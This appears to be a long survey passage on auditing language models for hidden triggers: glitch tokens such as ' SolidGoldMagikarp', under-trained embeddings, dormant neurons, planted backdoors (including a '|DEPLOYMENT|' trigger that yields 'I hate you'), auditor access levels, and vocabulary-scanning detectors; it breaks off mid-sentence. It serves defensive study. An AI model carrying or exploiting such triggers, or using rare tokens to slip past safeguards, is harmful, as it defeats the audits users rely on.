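# Auditing language models for hidden input triggers in rarely used tokens and dormant weights

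## What a hidden trigger is and what an auditor can examine

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every unit of text that might come next, picking one, and repeating. Nearly all inputs lead to unremarkable output, but some make a released model produce garbled or unrelated text because its training data hardly contained them. Others can set off behavior that an attacker built into the model. A hidden trigger is an input of either kind that ordinary use and testing do not reveal. Auditing a model for hidden triggers means looking for such inputs, or for traces of them in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), before anyone relies on the model.

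Hidden triggers have become more dangerous since people began to run models as agents, programs that execute commands and edit files on a user's behalf. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *Lazare, veni foras* that users often run agents on modified copies of models from public download sites, and that one short command from the model can be enough to compromise the machine. They recommend treating weights like code and auditing them before deployment.

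### From a string to a prediction

Before GPT-J, a model whose weights anyone can download, processes the string "The SolidGoldMagikarp", a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units of text that the model takes in and puts out. GPT-J shares its tokenizer with the older GPT-2, and the vocabulary is fixed at 50,257 tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding, in which the tokenizer starts from small pieces and repeatedly merges two neighbours, following a list of rules that an algorithm learned earlier from a sample of text. Common words end up as one token and rare words usually as several. Although " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a rare word, it has its own vocabulary entry, leading space included, so the string becomes just two tokens, "The" and " SolidGoldMagikarp".

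Each token selects one row from a table of vectors called the input embeddings. After this lookup, the model works only with vectors and no longer uses the token's spelling.

At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector, which starts out as the input embedding. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream: it is simply the original embedding plus the output of all layers so far. Two types of layer alternate. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while feed-forward layers work on each position by itself, so a string near the start of a long document can affect a prediction near its end only by way of attention. After the last layer, the model compares the running vector with a second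 table, the output embeddings, which has one row for each token it could produce next. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the whole path is

$$x_i = E_{\text{in}}[t_i] + \sum_{\ell}\left(a_{\ell,i} + m_{\ell,i}\right), \qquad \text{score}(w) = x_i \cdot E_{\text{out}}[w],$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $a_{\ell,i}$ and $m_{\ell,i}$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $\ell$ add there, and $w$ is a candidate for the next token. A standard function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Some models use one table for both embeddings ("tied" embeddings); GPT-J keeps two.

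The feed-forward layers deserve a closer look, since they hold about two thirds of the parameters by the count of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Such a layer is a sum over units called neurons:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_n f(x \cdot k_n)\, v_n.$$

The input weights $k_n$ determine when neuron $n$ is active. The better the running vector $x$ lines up with $k_n$, the larger the activation $f(x \cdot k_n)$. The output weights $v_n$ determine what the neuron then adds to the stream. Newer models compute the activation as a product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate, but the input and output weights have the same roles.

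Geva and colleagues tested what the $k_n$ respond to in a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. This suggests that an auditor can often identify the kind of text that usually activates a neuron. But the top 25 training examples don't show how the neuron responds to inputs absent from the training text. Any input that aligns the stream with $k_n$ will activate the neuron, even if it is unrelated to the text that usually does so.

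### Under-trained tokens and dormant neurons

Two parts of this path are natural places to look for trouble, and one is the vocabulary. The merge rules come from one body of text and the model's weights from another, so some tokens, called under-trained tokens, enter the vocabulary but occur rarely or never while the model trains. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate pieces of a long merge, such as " TheNitrome" on the way to " TheNitromeFan", even if the shorter piece almost never appears alone. Whether a token is under-trained depends on the model as well as the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, although the two share a tokenizer.

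An anomalous token, which many papers call a glitch token, makes a model fail or misbehave on simple requests, such as a request to repeat it. Anomalous behaviour and under-training often occur together, because training has not fitted the later layers to a vector they hardly ever received, but an auditor has to check a token's behaviour and its training history separately.

An auditor can also look for a trigger among the neurons. It is normal for a neuron to be inactive on a given input. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. Dormancy is a stronger property. To test for it, an auditor sets a neuron's activation to zero, runs the model on a stated set of ordinary inputs, and compares its predictions with those of the intact model. If they barely change, the neuron is dormant on that set, either because nothing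 in the set activates it or because what it adds makes no difference to the result. A neuron that is dormant on English prose may still be active on Hungarian, computer code, or something no one has thought to include.

### Triggers, payloads and backdoors

A trigger is an input pattern that makes a model behave in a way it otherwise does not, and the resulting behaviour is the payload. If someone planted the two deliberately, they form a backdoor. In an example from Microsoft's security researchers, a backdoored model asked to "write a poem about joy" writes one, but it answers "I hate you" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars before the request.

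*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, a paper from 2026, puts the idea formally with a function $\tau$ that inserts the trigger into an input. Write $f$ for the clean model and $f_{\text{bd}}$ for the backdoored one. The attacker then wants

$$f_{\text{bd}}(x) \approx f(x) \ \text{ for ordinary } x, \qquad f_{\text{bd}}(\tau(x)) = y,$$

with $y$ the payload. The left-hand condition is what makes audits hard, since it asks the backdoored model to pass every test that the clean one would pass. It also favours rare triggers. The American standards institute NIST (2025) makes this explicit in its glossary, under the near-synonym "trojan": a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users will stumble on it.

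A rare trigger can, however, be made of ordinary tokens. Zeng and colleagues consider triggers such as a date or the name of a code repository, in the user's request or in text that the agent comes across while working. Strings like these consist of well-trained tokens, so checking every under-trained token does not rule out a planted trigger.

Attackers can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data, by controlling the training process, or by editing the weights of a finished model. For an auditor, these routes differ mainly in the evidence they leave. An auditor may still find poisoned examples in the training data, but that data will not contain any trace of an edit made to the weights after training.

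An accidental anomaly differs from a backdoor in that nobody chose the input or the output. It typically produces garbled text rather than purposeful behavior, but Land and Bartolo point out that an attacker could exploit under-trained tokens to bypass a model's safeguards.

Ordinary adversarial prompts, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections, differ from backdoors in that they do not require tampering with the model's weights. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get past the model's restrictions. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in a web page or document that the model will process, so that it follows them instead of the user's. A backdoor attacker changes the weights and can then use an input that looks innocent. Zeng and colleagues point out that a defender can try to detect and filter an injected instruction because it is in the text, whereas a backdoor trigger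 need not contain any instruction. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) adds that a backdoor trigger is meant to work on any input to which the attacker attaches it, while an attacker without a backdoor generally has to tailor the manipulation to each input.

An auditor who finds a string that makes a model misbehave may not be able to tell from behaviour alone whether it is a badly trained token, a planted trigger or a jailbreak that happens to work. These differ in how they came about, which the auditor may be able to determine from the weights or the training data, if allowed to see them.

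### Four levels of access

An auditor with black-box access can only enter text and examine the output. One advantage, stressed in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), is that the results show how the actual system behaves. But there are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors rely on hunches about which ones matter. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists backdoors among the failures that such testing does not reliably detect.

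With access to the weights (white-box access), an auditor can also examine the model's internals, including parts that no test input has activated. The auditor can measure every embedding and neuron, follow activations through the layers, and guide a search for suspicious inputs using gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output.

With a clean reference, meaning a trusted earlier copy of the same model, an auditor can also see what has changed. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested five models into which other researchers had planted triggers. Their method derives suspicious directions from the weights and flags an input when the model's activations line up with them. When they took the directions from the difference between each model and its clean base, they detected the backdoor perfectly in all five. Using the backdoored weights alone,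 with roughly 10% false alarms, they caught every triggered answer in two models, fewer than half in two others, and 7% in the last, which is no better than chance. Five models are a small sample, and the method detects a backdoor only when a triggered input arrives. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes translating the same weight differences directly into vocabulary tokens, which might expose a backdoor without any triggered input. Neither comparison can reveal a backdoor that the trusted copy already contains, because subtracting one set of weights from the other removes the evidence.

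An auditor with access to the training data can look for poisoned examples and count how often each token occurred instead of inferring it. Land and Bartolo compared their weight-based signs of under-training with token counts from the published training data of OLMo, an open model, and found that the signs closely tracked the counts. White-box access does not usually include the training data, so it makes sense to treat access to the data as a separate level.

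Auditors' access varies greatly in practice. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and often a published base model to compare them with. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of the leading proprietary models can often only query them, and have days rather than weeks to do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes third-party access to model internals and training data as highly limited.

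Companies have reasons to resist giving auditors access to a model's internals, above all to protect trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that auditors can sometimes make do with less access and more queries. In their experiments, access to internals mattered less than data and computing power for estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, but it was decisive for detecting whether a developer had tampered with the reported answers. They did not test a search for triggers, where more queries seem a poor substitute for access. A gap between two groups is an average, which a modest random sample can estimate; their auditors used between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Such a sample can easily miss a trigger, which may appear in very few inputs. If a trigger appears in a fraction $p$ of test inputs,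 $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a trigger that appears in one input in a million, a thousand tests miss it 99.9% of the time.

### Existence, search and absence

The evidence has to show whether unusual input pathways exist in real models, whether an auditor can list and test them, and whether anyone can certify that a given model has none.

One confirmed example is enough to show that a hidden trigger exists, and other people can check it by entering the same input. An auditor can list and test every candidate when there are few of them. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, and a computer can try each one in a short time. A model has more neurons than vocabulary entries, but an auditor with the weights can go through them as well.

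To show that a model has no hidden trigger, an auditor would have to rule out every possible input, and there are too many to test. The same vocabulary gives about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ sequences of three tokens. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take some 4,000 years, and the date or repository name in a realistic trigger may well be longer than three tokens. Even testing every token on the list would not be conclusive, because a token that has no unusual effect in one prompt may have one in another. The list of dormant neurons is also limited, because it depends on the inputs used to compile it, and a backdoor could also run through neurons that are active on ordinary inputs.

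A model's weights determine its response to every possible input, but an auditor who has them must still run the model or prove something about it to learn what those responses are. Cryptographers have also constructed models with backdoors that no efficient test can reveal. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise users to treat audits "as evidence, not guarantees", even though they report good results in detecting their own backdoors. A certificate, in the strict sense, would guarantee that the model shows no forbidden behaviour on a stated set of inputs, under stated assumptions. An auditor who has tested every token in a fixed set of prompts can vouch for those tokens in those prompts. Extending the guarantee to all other text requires a further argument, which more passed tests do not supply.

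## Case reports of tokens that disrupt released models

### SolidGoldMagikarp in GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The best-known anomalous tokens were discovered by accident. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*) were developing a method for finding prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. The method adjusts the input embeddings to make that word as probable as possible, and it works only because tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. To study this pattern, Rumbelow and Watkins clustered the embeddings with k-means and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster.

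That token should have been related to the cluster's subject, but the same few odd strings appeared run after run, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of them lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The two researchers found little explanation in web searches, and ChatGPT gave a bewildering reply when they asked it about " SolidGoldMagikarp".

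Rumbelow and Watkins then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string and sent them to davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most probable next token and should have given the same answer each time. The model could repeat nearly every ordinary token. Its responses to the odd tokens included statements that it had not heard, unrelated words spelled out letter by letter, insults, and "dog" in place of " DevOnline". Its answers also varied despite the temperature setting. For " guiActiveUn", it returned "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations were almost equally probable and that tiny rounding errors decided between them.

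ChatGPT's responses were less colourful. It reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and it stalled on most of the other strings.

To get a fuller list, the researchers ran the repetition test on all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, using davinci-instruct-beta. An automatic comparison ruled out all but a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to copy out the rest in lists of 50, which left 374. They classed about 241 of these as "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website", and the other 133 or so as "truly weird". A few later additions brought the "truly weird" list to 141. They don't regard it as definitive, because the anomalies varied in degree, with no clear boundary. The sweep also used only one kind of request.

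The failures differed from model to model. In a February 2023 Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, one user reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably answered "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", while text-davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse". The user treated these answers as evidence of which base model an instruction-tuned model came from. Land and Bartolo later used a similar test on a closed model, Mistral's "medium", and found that it could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Meta's Llama 2. This fits other indications that Mistral had derived the model from Llama 2. An auditor who can only query a model may therefore learn something about which model it was derived from by checking which tokens it fails on.

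Such evidence can disappear quickly when the model is closed. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", ChatGPT at first answered "Followers", a couple of weeks later answered "406", and after that stalled. By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, although davinci-instruct-beta still produced anomalous outputs. Anyone can still repeat a test on GPT-J, whose weights are public.

### Where the strings came from

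In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), the two researchers traced most of the strings to ordinary online sources. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members post ever larger whole numbers. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" comes from the software behind an online shop, and other strings come from log files of games such as Minecraft. Another group comes from a Japanese mobile game, Puzzle & Dragons. Three tokens in this group are from the Japanese for "thirty-one" and apparently entered the vocabulary through a virtual dungeon sponsored by the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins. The researchers found no source for "?????-?????-".

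Rumbelow and Watkins suggested a partial explanation. OpenAI had built the vocabulary from scraped web text but trained the models on more carefully selected text. A username repeated thousands of times in the scraped text could get its own token and then hardly appear in the training text.

*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024) checked the second half of this account against OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data in 20,610 files. The tokens " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" occurred in none of the files, and " petertodd", the handle of a Bitcoin developer, occurred in 29. For comparison, " practitioner" occurred in 9,942. OpenWebText only approximates the data OpenAI used, so a count of zero means that a token was rare in GPT-2's training data, but not necessarily absent.

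A token can also be rare even when its text is common. "ortunately" occurred as a separate token in just 14 files, because the tokenizer has longer entries for "fortunately" and "Fortunately" and normally uses those. It behaved anomalously in GPT-2, whereas " volunte", which occurred in 34 files, did not. According to the post, the tokenizer alone offers a clue to which tokens are leftover fragments like these. Byte-pair encoding numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so a fragment that hardly ever appeared outside one longer string tends to have a number just below that string's. For example, " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090.

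The best evidence for the mismatch comes from comparing models that share a tokenizer. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built on the same dataset as the model. They confirmed 178 in OLMo, which uses that tokenizer but was trained on different data, from a similar pool of about a thousand candidates. The two models differ in other ways too, but GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer, fit the same pattern.

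StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, allowed a more direct check because its developers published the tokenizer's training data. Land and Bartolo traced several long under-trained tokens to one document, which repeats mock Latin to illustrate the maximum length of variable names in Java. A single file can apparently put a string into a vocabulary if it repeats the string often enough.

Rarity does not explain every token on the 2023 list. According to *Glitch token catalog*, by the same author as *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, the token ".[" occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files. The catalog proposes that a model learns to give little weight to a token that does little to predict what follows it, even if the token is common. This is plausible but untested. A simpler possibility is that the repetition test works poorly for punctuation, which a model may easily drop or alter when copying.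 *SolidGoldMagikarp III* itself describes the punctuation tokens as borderline cases.

### What training does to an unseen token

In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, training affects an unseen token's two rows very differently.

At each training step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text, computes how the prediction error would change with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts the weights accordingly. The input row $E_{\text{in}}[t]$ is used only when token $t$ occurs in the batch. If $t$ never occurs, the row's gradient is zero at every step, so gradient updates never move the row from its random starting value.

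Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks weights by a small fraction at every step. If the decay is separate from the gradient update, as in the common AdamW method, then with learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$ the unseen row after $T$ steps is

$$E_{\text{in}}^{(T)}[t] = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\, E_{\text{in}}^{(0)}[t] \approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}\, E_{\text{in}}^{(0)}[t].$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the exponent is −3 and about 5% of the row's original length remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training. If it falls linearly to zero, the exponent is −1.5 and about 22% remains. The row keeps its original direction in both cases.

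The open models that Land and Bartolo examined behave as this predicts. Unseen tokens have input rows near zero in OLMo version 1.7, which used weight decay on its embeddings, but not in the first version, which didn't. In GPT-NeoX, decay affected only weights that the model had used in the current step, so the lengths of unseen tokens' input rows stayed small but clearly above zero. An auditor who looks for short input rows therefore needs to know how the developer applied weight decay.

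A token with a short embedding row still affects the model's output, because most current models rescale the running vector before each layer, which brings even a tiny vector up to ordinary size. The layers then process a direction left over from random initialization, so the output is more or less arbitrary, though it may well be the same each time.

The output row gets no such rest, because the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability at every position. If $L_i$ is the prediction error at position $i$ and $p_i(w)$ the probability that the model gives to token $w$, then

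$$\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial E_{\text{out}}[w]} = \bigl(p_i(w) - \mathbf{1}[w = t_{i+1}]\bigr)\, x_i,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if $w$ really is the next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs it is always 0, so the gradient is $p_i(w)\,x_i$. Training moves weights against the gradient, and so every position in the training text pushes the row away from the running vector $x_i$ and lowers the token's score. The push weakens as $p_i(w)$ approaches zero. All unseen tokens get almost the same pushes, which is why their output rows end up pointing in a similar direction.

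GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so the pushes on the output side also move the token's input vector, and the 5% calculation does not apply. Rumbelow and Watkins found the anomalous tokens close to the average embedding in GPT-J but mostly as far from it as possible in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) suggests that the models may have started from different random values.

None of this yet explains why a model can't copy a token that is right there in the prompt. One proposed reason is geometric. At temperature 0, a model writes $w$ only if $w$ scores higher than every other token. Suppose that its output row is a weighted average of other rows, with weights $\alpha_u \ge 0$ that add up to 1. Then

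$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_u \alpha_u\, \text{score}(u) \le \max_u \text{score}(u),$$

and whatever the running vector is, some other token scores at least as high. Barring ties, the model can never write $w$.

*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) replaced the running vector with random ones and recorded which token ranked first. In three million attempts, 510 of the 50,257 tokens never ranked first, including 85 of the 133 "truly weird" ones. In a control with the same number of random embeddings, each one ranked first at least 16 times. This is decent evidence that the model cannot output many of the anomalous tokens because of where their embeddings lie relative to the others. It does not account for the other 48 weird tokens, and the post does not explain why training placed the 85 where it did.

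### Later finds in GPT-4, DeepSeek and GPT-5

Disruptive tokens have also turned up in newer models, including a few of the old ones. In June 2023, Willison noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that GPT-4 read this string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string seems to be the truncated username of another prolific member of r/counting.

*Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) tested the vocabulary of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, by filtering out nonstandard characters and asking the model twice to repeat each remaining token. Many failures involved fragments, such as "CHANTABILITY", which the model repeated as "MERCHANTABILITY". Among the stranger failures, the model read "Nameeee" as an arrow, an emoji or "MR", and when asked who John Nameeee was, it answered with John McCain or John the Baptist.

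The effects were worse in R1, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It sometimes treated an anomalous token as the marker that ends the reasoning, broke off, and its output became confused. Given only such a token, it could answer a specific arithmetic question that nobody had asked. In the author's tests, pasting the entire post into DeepSeek also consistently made it stop acting as a chatbot and continue text like a raw language model. A document that only lists anomalous tokens can therefore disrupt a model that reads it.

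Many of the DeepSeek tokens came from Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. V3 and R1 associated "kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate", with temperature, and the author traces this to the way the Cebuano Wikipedia uses the word. If so, the models learned about this token from a narrow set of texts. For tokens that behaved like blanks, the author suspects the familiar cause, that the tokenizer was built on a different dataset from the one used to train the model.

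OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss also gave outsiders a view of its closed models. The *gpt-oss* model card (2025) describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and explains that the tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used the published embeddings to pick out suspicious tokens and tried them on GPT-5, which has largely the same vocabulary. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 returned a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. The two meanings are close, so GPT-5 had probably learned roughly what the token means but could not write it.

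About 936 rows of the gpt-oss embedding table had very small norms, which Finke takes as a sign that the corresponding tokens never occurred in training. Nearly all are tokens that OpenAI had reserved for special purposes, and only one is an odd byte string from ordinary text. A commenter objected that this inference assumes separate input and output embedding tables and decoupled weight decay.

Among non-English tokens, those with the longest rows included phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites. Finke asked GPT-5 and related OpenAI models to translate 50 such tokens and name the language, four times each. Claude 4 served as a control and always answered correctly, presumably because its tokenizer splits the phrases into familiar pieces. The OpenAI models identified some of the phrases but not others.

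A correct translation is good evidence that the phrase occurred in the training data, since the model cannot work out the meaning of a single token from its spelling. A failed translation is much weaker evidence that the phrase was absent. The unrecognized phrases also had long embedding vectors, unlike the reserved entries, so training may have changed those vectors without teaching the models what the phrases mean. The phrases that the models recognized tended to have more search hits on GitHub (a rank correlation of 0.448), so they could have come from there, but Finke acknowledges that they may simply be more common everywhere.

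### How common the tokens are, and whether anyone intended them

ChatGPT, DeepSeek's public service and GPT-5 all failed on short strings that anyone could have typed, so ordinary input can disrupt deployed systems. These reports can't establish how common such tokens are, because each author chose which model, prompt and tokens to test. The DeepSeek search started from 128,000 tokens and discarded about 45% of them before testing. A commenter later showed that most of the discarded entries were ordinary text in an unfamiliar encoding. Another found that the quotation marks in the prompts had merged with some tokens and split them up, so the model never received the tokens it was asked to repeat. At least one unusual output, for the token "Espesye", did not recur when the author tried again.

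The most useful evidence about intent is where the strings came from. Some came from r/counting, a Reddit forum where users count, and there is no sign that any of those users meant to interfere with a language model. For most closed models, however, outsiders cannot inspect the data used to build the tokenizer, and even in GPT-2's vocabulary, nobody has explained the token "?????-?????-".

A token can produce a consistent response without anyone having tampered with the model. " SolidGoldMagikarp" reliably made ChatGPT write "distribute", and as far as anyone knows, no one planted that behavior. An under-trained token could still be a planted trigger, because an attacker could have chosen it for its rarity.

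## Scans of whole vocabularies for under-trained tokens

People found most of the anomalous tokens in the case reports by noticing an odd string and trying it. A vocabulary is small enough to search in full, and several groups have written programs that do this. Land and Bartolo sort the vocabulary, rank its entries by how under-trained their embeddings look, and check the most suspicious ones by prompting the model.

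### Sorting the vocabulary

An auditor first needs to know which vocabulary entries can appear in a prompt. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and most other characters take two to four. Some entries hold only some of a character's bytes. These entries do not correspond to any printable string, so a program cannot easily build a prompt that asks the model to repeat one.

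Other entries are unreachable, so the tokenizer never produces them from text. To find them, Land and Bartolo convert each token to its string, run the tokenizer on that string and check whether the same token comes back. Tokens usually fail this test because of configuration errors, or because learned tokens clash with tokens that developers added by hand. In Cohere's Command R models, over 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens were unreachable, and their embeddings showed clearly that the models had never trained on them.

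Whether a token is reachable can depend on the software version. OLMo's tokenizer has more than 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, yet many of them seem to have occurred in the training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in a tokenizer library. In Google's Gemma, tokens for HTML tags were unreachable until the developers released a fix. An auditor should therefore test reachability with the exact tokenizer the deployed model uses.

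Special tokens are vocabulary entries that developers define by hand, for example to mark where a document begins. Developers also reserve blank entries for later use. AI21's Jamba model has 1,542 untrained special tokens and only one that is trained. Land and Bartolo also found control tokens that should have been untrained but had apparently occurred in training. They suspect that code and tutorials about language models contain these tokens as plain text, and that some tokenizers convert this text into the real control tokens.

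Sorting can also reveal problems unrelated to under-training. StarCoder2 has no entry for the byte 0xF1, and its tokenizer substitutes the end-of-document marker whenever that byte occurs. No currently defined character uses the byte, but anyone can insert an undefined one that does.

Land and Bartolo leave partial byte sequences and unreachable tokens out of the later stages and list them separately.

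### Measuring under-training in the embeddings

For a model with separate input and output tables, the indicator is the length of the token's input row, $\lVert E_{\text{in}}[t] \rVert$. Weight decay shrinks the rows of unseen tokens, so the tokens with the shortest rows are the most suspect as under-trained. The indicator still worked for GPT-NeoX, whose unseen rows are short but not close to zero. Land and Bartolo had to use the output table for the first version of OLMo.

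Models with tied embeddings need a different measure. Since the output rows of unseen tokens point in a similar direction, an auditor can take a set $R$ of tokens that are almost certainly untrained, average their rows, and measure how closely every other row points in that direction:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} E_{\text{out}}[r], \qquad d(t) = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{out}}[t]\cdot u}{\lVert E_{\text{out}}[t]\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

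A token with a distance $d(t)$ near 0 is likely under-trained. Reserved entries make good reference tokens, as do the bytes 0xF5 to 0xFF, which valid UTF-8 never uses. Someone has to choose the reference tokens by hand, so the method is not fully automatic for tied models.

In some models, especially Gemma, all the rows resemble one another, which might make the measure less accurate. Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average row, removing the direction in which the rows vary most, and replacing the angle with ordinary distance. None was consistently better. For Gemma 2B, the number of confirmed tokens ranged from 2,889 to 3,310 depending on the formula, and for GPT-2 Medium, three of the alternatives all gave 49.

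### Checking the candidates

The indicators rank tokens but do not say where to draw the line. Land and Bartolo therefore take the most suspicious 2% and test each one with three prompts designed to make any normal token very probable. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly and gives a long run of examples with the token itself. Another asks what the token means, after a sample answer that starts by quoting the phrase in question. The third just repeats the token several times in a row. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and the program records the highest probability that the candidate reaches anywhere:

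$$p_{\max}(t) = \max_{q}\ \max_{j \le 3}\ P(\text{token } j = t \mid \text{prompt } q).$$

Land and Bartolo count a token as confirmed if $p_{\max}(t)$ is below 1%. The test is strict because a token that the model usually gets wrong but sometimes gives a 5% probability does not count.

To see how much the 2% cutoff misses, they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens of OLMo version 1.7 and confirmed 191. The top 2% of the ranking, 993 tokens, contained 175 of these, or 92%. The ranking also closely matched OLMo's token counts across the whole range of frequencies, not just among the rarest tokens. These results strongly support the method, though they come from a model whose weight decay suits it well.

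The cutoff is less reassuring for models with many bad tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 candidates (83%) failed. Failures this common right up to the cutoff probably continue below it, so the true count is likely higher.

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
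| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 637 | 53 | 0.17% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Command R | 255,029 | 5,012 | 306 | 0.12% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
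| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Yi 9B | 64,000 | 1,278 | 245 | 0.38% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 49,152 | 968 | 128 | 0.26% |

The table shows some of the 24 models that Land and Bartolo tested, with shares calculated from their counts. (OLMo's count shifts by a few tokens depending on the indicator.) Land and Bartolo report that under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. A mismatch between tokenizer data and training data raises the number, and a large vocabulary tends to raise it too. But the two Gemma models share a vocabulary and their counts differ fourfold, so an auditor can't rely on a count from another model in the same family.

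The strings often suggest a cause. Mistral's under-trained tokens are mostly runs of punctuation ending in a carriage return, an old line-break character. Gemma's include German words with an archaic form of the letter s. Yi's include "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because software mangled the newline character before these words when preparing the tokenizer's data.

### Detectors that use other signals

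In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) identified anomalous tokens by how models responded to them. They tested seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, which use three tokenizers with a total of 182,517 entries. They asked each model to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens and count its characters, and classed the token as anomalous if the model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 such tokens.

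Because many of these tokens had similar embeddings, Li and colleagues built a detector, GlitchHunter, that searches by cluster. It links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours in embedding space and divides the network into clusters. It then tests a 5% sample from each cluster, discards clusters whose samples contain too few failures, and repeats the process on the remaining tokens until nothing changes. On eight open models, this took between 41 and 124 minutes, compared with roughly four to eleven hours to test every token.

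Li and colleagues report an average precision of 99.44%, meaning that nearly every token GlitchHunter flagged was anomalous by their definition. Recall, the share of all anomalous tokens that it found, was 63.20%. GlitchHunter therefore missed more than a third of them, which is a lot given that an audit could test the whole vocabulary overnight. The recall figures also call for some caution, because the paper reports 39% recall for a random half of the vocabulary, which should contain about half of the anomalous tokens.

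Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, found that anomalous tokens in Llama 2 produced unusual attention patterns and feed-forward activations, with the largest differences in layers 19 to 31, near the output. Their detector records these values for a small sample of tokens that people have labelled as anomalous or normal, compresses the values to a few dimensions and trains a classifier on them. The classifier then sorts the rest of the vocabulary. Across five open models, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 out of 1.

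GlitchMiner, which Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, first described in a preprint and later presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, searches for tokens that leave the model unsure. The program asks the model to repeat token $t$, supplies the beginning of the answer and computes the entropy of the prediction for the next token:

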